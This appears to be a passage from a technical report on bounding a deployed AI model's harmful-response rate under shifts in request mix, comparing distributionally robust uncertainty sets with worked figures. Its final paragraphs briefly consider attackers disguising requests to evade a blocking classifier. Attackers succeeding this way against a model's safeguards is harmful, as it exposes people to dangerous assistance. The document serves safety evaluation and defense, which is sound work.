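Some knowledge about traffic can't be expressed as separate ranges. For example, an expert might be confident that requests from D make up at most a twentieth of chemistry questions, without knowing how common chemistry questions will be. This limit is still linear, but the developer needs standard linear-programming software to handle it instead of the four steps.

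The same approach works for one-in-$n$ levels. The developer maximizes the overall exceedance probability, $\sum_k w'_k S_k(t)$, at each threshold $t$, then finds the threshold where this maximum equals $1/n$. The order for filling the strata can change with the threshold, because a stratum with many moderate scores may have few extreme ones.

### Contamination and total variation

A developer may prefer to set one limit on how far the whole mix can move. In the contamination model, a fraction $e$ of future traffic can be anything at all, and the rest follows the estimated mix. The worst case puts the whole fraction in the most dangerous stratum, so

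$$\theta_{\max} = (1-e)\,\theta + e\, p_{\max}.$$

With $e = 0.0001$, the total is $1.11 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the estimate, even though 99.99% of traffic is unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues credit the model to the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964 to describe data with some arbitrary outliers.

Total variation measures the share of traffic that has to change strata to turn one mix into the other:

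$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |w'_k - w_k| \le \delta .$$

In the worst case, a share $\delta$ moves from the safest stratum to the most dangerous one. As long as the safest stratum has that much traffic to lose, the total is

$$\theta_{\max} = \theta + \delta\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min}).$$

For $\delta = 0.0001$, this is also $1.11 \times 10^{-6}$. The two models differ only in where the displaced traffic comes from, which hardly matters here because almost none of it would have caused a failure.

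Some sources, including *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011), leave out the factor of one half. Under their definition, a limit of 0.0001 allows only half as much traffic to move.

### Ratio limits

A ratio limit caps each stratum's weight at $G$ times its estimate: $w'_k \le G\,w_k$. The developer again assigns as much weight as the limit allows to each stratum in turn, starting with the most dangerous. With $G = 2$, the weights of D, C and B all double, A has the remaining 80% of traffic, and the total is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The total cannot exceed $G\theta$, because no stratum's contribution grows by more than a factor of $G$.

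*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) reaches the same set by considering how badly a model could perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Such a subpopulation can overrepresent any kind of case by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, so a ratio limit of $G$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/G$. The worst subpopulation consists of the most dangerous cases, and its average loss is the conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of tail risk in finance. With a ratio limit of 2, the worst-case failure rate is the average over the most dangerous half of the traffic.

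Li and colleagues suggest basing $\alpha$ on the smallest group that the model must serve well. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they use the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older, which gives an $\alpha$ of 5%. In the invented deployment, this corresponds to a ratio limit of 20 and a total of $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$.

A single ratio limit for every stratum can allow some very unlikely mixes. With $G = 10$, B could grow from 10% of traffic to 99% and everyday requests could disappear. That does little harm to the estimate here, because D still accounts for 90% of the resulting total of $1.11 \times 10^{-6}$. If B were more dangerous, the developer would need a separate limit for each stratum.

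### Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets

Ben-Tal and colleagues recommend sets based on a divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions with a convex function $\phi$:

$$\sum_k w_k\, \phi\!\left(\frac{w'_k}{w_k}\right) \le r .$$

Choosing $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives a chi-square set, with the limit $\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)^2/w_k \le r$. (Ben-Tal and colleagues call this the modified chi-square distance, and Kuhn and colleagues the Pearson divergence.) Its worst-case total is

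$$\theta_{\max} = \theta + \sqrt{r\,V}, \qquad V = \sum_k w_k\,(p_k - \theta)^2 .$$

To derive this, we write the change in the total as $\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)(p_k - \theta)$, where subtracting $\theta$ makes no difference because the changes in the weights sum to zero. We then divide the first factor by $\sqrt{w_k}$, multiply the second by it, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The maximum occurs when each weight changes in proportion to $w_k(p_k - \theta)$, provided this leaves no weight negative. In the invented deployment, $V$ is about $10^{-9}$, and nearly all of it comes from D.

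Choosing $\phi(t) = t\ln t - t + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats:

$$\sum_k w'_k \ln\frac{w'_k}{w_k} \le r .$$

The worst mix multiplies each weight by $e^{p_k/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more traffic to dangerous strata, and the developer lowers it until the divergence reaches $r$. Equivalently,

$$\theta_{\max} = \min_{\lambda > 0}\left\{\lambda r + \lambda \ln \sum_k w_k\, e^{p_k/\lambda}\right\},$$

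which requires a search over only one number, however many strata there are. This is a special case of a formula that Ben-Tal and colleagues prove for divergence sets in general. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the general form of the worst mix, in which the factor applied to each weight depends only on that stratum's failure rate.

For small $r$, the Kullback–Leibler total is approximately $\theta + \sqrt{2rV}$. This approximation can be far too low when the dangerous stratum is rare, because it assumes small relative changes in the stratum weights. At $r = 0.00014$, D's weight rises tenfold, and the approximation gives $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ when the exact total is $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$.

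### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, starts from the traffic sample instead of a distance. His main example is predicting the color of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would add a small prior count to each color. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes only the total prior count, $s$, and covers every way of dividing it among the colors.

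If $M_k$ of $M$ sampled requests fall in stratum $k$, its expected weight lies between $M_k/(M+s)$ and $(M_k+s)/(M+s)$. The expected total is highest when all the imaginary requests are in the most dangerous stratum. That is the contamination formula with

$$e = \frac{s}{M+s}.$$

Bernard (2006) reports in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the suggested values of $s$ are 1 and 2. Larger values make the ranges wider, and as $s$ grows without limit, the data stop having any effect. With a million requests, ten of them from D, and $s = 2$, the highest expected total is $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$.

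This is an upper limit on an expected value, and the true weight could easily be higher. For a 95% limit, the developer uses the most pessimistic distribution in the model, a Beta distribution with parameters $M_k + s$ and $M - M_k$. With $s = 1$, the limit for D is 0.000017, or 1.7 times its estimate. If D had not appeared, the limit would be $1 - 0.05^{1/M}$, the same as the upper bound on a failure rate after $M$ tests with no failures.

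### How the shape of the set changes the answer

A tenfold rise in D's weight brings the total to about $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$, and every kind of set except the ratio limit includes this rise even at a size that looks tiny. The second column of the table gives the smallest size at which each kind of set includes the rise. The third gives the smallest size at which it includes an ordinary change, in which one percentage point of traffic moves from A to B. That change by itself would raise $\theta$ by less than 1%. The last column gives the worst total in a set of the size in the third column.

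| Set | Size that allows a tenfold rise in D | Size that allows one point to move from A to B | Worst total at the size in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.00009 | 0.011 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Total variation | 0.00009 | 0.01 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Ratio limit | 10 | 1.10 | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Chi-square | 0.00081 | 0.0011 | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.00014 | 0.00054 | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |

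All five sets in the last column include the same harmless change, but their worst totals differ by a factor of about 900. Total variation measures only how much traffic moves, so the same one percentage point could all move to D, making it 1,000 times as common. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets penalize large relative changes more, but still let D become about 12 and 24 times as common, respectively. The ratio limit lets D grow by only 10%.

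The shape of the set therefore matters as much as its size. A ratio limit caps the total at $G$ times the estimate, but a small limit on how much traffic can move gives no comparable protection when one stratum is rare and very dangerous. However, if D's estimated weight is much too low, the cap from the ratio limit will also be much too low.

### Choosing the set from evidence

Ben-Tal and colleagues ask that a set be consistent with the available data, have a statistical meaning and be easy to compute with. Computation is easy with a few strata and a linear total, so the evidence for the set needs the most attention.

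For sampling error, they choose the radius that makes the set an approximate confidence region for the true mix:

$$r = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2M}\,\chi^2_{K-1,\,1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{K-1,\,1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, and $\phi''(1)$ is 2 for the chi-square set and 1 for the Kullback–Leibler set. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses the same rule. With four strata, a million requests and 95% confidence, the chi-square set has radius $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$ and a worst-case total of $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$, while the Kullback–Leibler set has radius $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ and a worst-case total of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The totals are close because the rule adjusts the sizes of both sets to the same data.

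The rule fails when the sample misses a stratum. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Kullback–Leibler and Pearson sets exclude any distribution that gives weight to a stratum with an estimated probability of zero. Of 100,000-request samples, 37% contain no requests from D, and the sets built from them exclude the true mix. A nominal 95% set therefore includes the true mix at most 63% of the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues warn that the confidence level is only approximate and describe a correction for smaller samples, but adjusting the radius can't make the set include mixes that contain the missing stratum.

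Swapping the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this problem. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the resulting likelihood set contains every distribution that gives the observed data at least a chosen probability. With 100,000 requests and none from D, the 95% radius still allows D a weight of 0.000039, and the worst-case total is $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$.

None of this accounts for changes in traffic after the sample was taken. We could calculate the chosen distance between successive past periods and use the largest value, but the result depends heavily on which distance we choose. Writing and technical help together fell from 48% to about 29% of ChatGPT messages in a year, so the total variation was at least 0.19. If 19% of traffic could move to any category, the worst total would be 0.0019, about 17,000 times the estimate. That total assumes that almost a fifth of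 traffic could become requests for nerve agents, which the data don't support.

It is better to limit the weight of the dangerous stratum, D, separately. If a million past requests include ten from D, the 97.5% upper limit on D's past weight is 0.0000184. Letting the weight grow by a factor of 2.5, about the largest effect of changing traffic in OpenAI's replay experiments, raises the limit to 0.000046. The developer can also limit C to 2.5 times its estimate and let up to 19% of all traffic change strata. The worst mix then has D and C at their limits and the rest of the moved traffic in B, for a total of $4.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that problems combining divergences and linear limits in this way remain easy to solve.

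The factor of 2.5 is still a judgment, since the replay experiments involved much more common misbehaviors. Testing the set against past deployments helps only a little. Four deployments provide three changes, and even if all three fell inside the set, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a change falls outside it would be 63%. Experts can add limits based on how many people have the relevant knowledge or how quickly a new attack could spread, but they should say what would change their minds.

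### A stratum nobody listed

Any list of strata may leave out a kind of request that turns out to be dangerous. The developer can add a stratum for everything else, with an upper limit $u_0$ on its weight. If nobody has tested these requests, their failure rate could be 1, and the stratum adds $u_0$ to the worst-case total.

The set must include mixes that give this stratum some traffic. If the stratum's estimated weight is zero, a ratio limit can't include such mixes, because any multiple of zero is zero. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets can't either, for the reason already given. Contamination, total variation, the likelihood set and explicit ranges all can.

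Walley designed his model for cases where the possible outcomes are unknown. He requires that inferences not depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes, so dividing one stratum into ten does not change the limits for the rest. With 100,000 requests and $s = 2$, the expected share of all unseen kinds of request combined is at most 0.00002.

That limit can be much too low, because it ignores how varied the sample is. In the earlier example, the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds seen only once, was 0.2%, a hundred times Walley's limit. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories. It treats a new category that the analyst can describe in advance separately from one that nobody has described. For a developer, the first could be a known type of weapons request that has not yet appeared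 in the logs, and the second a danger no one has thought of.

Testing can lower the upper bound on the contribution of unlisted requests that already occur. The developer samples requests that fit none of the named strata and runs them through the model. If such requests make up 0.2% of traffic and 1,000 of them produce no failures, the bound falls from 0.002 to about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. This is still more than 50 times $\theta$, and it doesn't cover kinds of request that appear only after release. The developer should report this term separately so that it doesn't hide what the tests have shown about the named strata.

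### Adding uncertainty about the failure rates

So far the failure rates have been fixed. Suppose that the set of mixes contains the true mix with probability at least $1-a_1$, and that upper bounds $p_k^+$ on all the failure rates hold together with probability at least $1-a_2$. Then

$$P\!\left(\theta \le \max_{w' \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w'_k\, p_k^+\right) \ge 1 - a_1 - a_2 .$$

The bound on the total can fail only if the set misses the true mix or at least one rate exceeds its bound. The probability that at least one of these errors occurs is at most $a_1 + a_2$, even if the errors are dependent. The developer can make all $K$ rate bounds hold at once with confidence at least $1 - a_2$ by calculating each one at confidence $1 - a_2/K$.

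D appeared in ten of a million requests and produced ten failures in 1,000 tests. The 97.5% upper limits are 0.0000184 for its weight and 0.0183 for its failure rate. Their product, $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$, is an upper bound on D's contribution with at least 95% confidence. This bound is 1.6 times the top of the simulated interval in the earlier example because it assumes both quantities are at their upper limits at once.

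If no test fails in any stratum, separate bounds on the rates are unnecessary. The joint bound for a known mix is $\max_k (w_k/m_k)\ln(1/a_2)$, where $m_k$ is the number of tests in stratum $k$. Taking the worst case over the mixes replaces each weight by its highest value in the set:

$$\theta \le \max_k\left(\frac{u_k}{m_k}\right)\ln\frac{1}{a_2}.$$

This example uses the ranges from the first table and 3 million tests without a failure, allocated in proportion to the estimated traffic except that D's count is raised to 1,000. If the ranges contain the true mix with 97.5% probability, the total failure rate is below $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ with at least 95% confidence. B determines this bound because its weight could be twice its estimate and the developer added no extra tests there.

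The value of $a_1$ must apply to future traffic, not just the traffic in old logs. The rate bounds also fail if the requests within a stratum change, as they would after the posted attack described earlier. One remedy is to make such attacks a separate stratum. At the volume and success rate assumed in that example, the attacks would add $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to the total.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

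Critics argue that worst-case methods give answers that are either useless or arbitrary. Kuhn and colleagues say that classical robust optimization can be overly conservative because it treats every value in the set alike and considers only the worst. Li and colleagues say that researchers often choose distances such as divergences for mathematical convenience, that the resulting changes are hard to interpret, and that models trained against them are often too conservative. Pietrantuono and colleagues note that a worst case over candidate profiles "depends crucially on how accurately the space of candidate profiles is captured". They add that conservative methods typically require longer and more expensive testing to show that a system meets its target.

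The invented deployment supports much of this criticism. Two developers could both say they had allowed for a one-point change in traffic, but the one who picked total variation and a radius of 0.01 would report a total about 900 times the estimate, and the one who picked a ratio limit of 1.1 would report a total 10% above the estimate.

Comparing worst-case totals can also change which model appears safer. Suppose a new model halves D's failure rate to 0.005 but raises B's tenfold, to one in a million. At the estimated mix, the new model's total is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, higher than the old model's $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$. With contamination of 0.0001, the new model's worst-case total is $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$, lower than the old model's $1.11 \times 10^{-6}$. The choice between them depends on how seriously the developer takes a possible rise in D's share of traffic, so a report that gave only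 one of these comparisons would be misleading.

One reply is to report how large a change would bring the total to the tolerance, so that readers can judge whether such a change is plausible. The break-even weight does this for one stratum. Li and colleagues propose a similar threshold, the smallest subpopulation size $\alpha$ at which the worst average loss is still acceptable. For a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, that size is 11% of traffic, which corresponds to a ratio limit of 9.0. The total variation needed to reach the same tolerance is 0.00009, which means making D about ten times as common. Without that explanation, the figure would sound alarmingly small. Break-even figures are therefore most useful when they refer to a particular stratum, though someone still has to decide whether a tenfold rise is plausible.

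Another reply is that the limits need not be arbitrary. In this deployment, nearly all of the worst-case total comes from D at its highest plausible weight, so most of the disagreement about distances and radii is about how large D's share of traffic could plausibly be. Analysts can partly answer that from logs, past changes and expert judgment. This works less well when several strata are dangerous or the most dangerous one is missing from the list.

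A developer can also enforce a limit by controlling usage. Suppose the service blocks requests that a classifier assigns to D, and the classifier catches 90% of D requests, so only a tenth reach the model. Attempts could then rise to about 99 times D's estimated weight before the total reached $10^{-6}$, compared with 9.9 times without the classifier. This assumes that the failure rates come from tests without the classifier. Otherwise the calculation counts its benefit twice. Limiting how many flagged requests each account can send would also help against persistent users, unless they open more accounts.

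Such a control has to work against people trying to get around it. If attackers learned to disguise their requests and the classifier's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, five times as many requests would get through even if the number of attempts stayed the same. The developer would then have to calculate D's upper limit from the lowest plausible sensitivity rather than the sensitivity measured before release.
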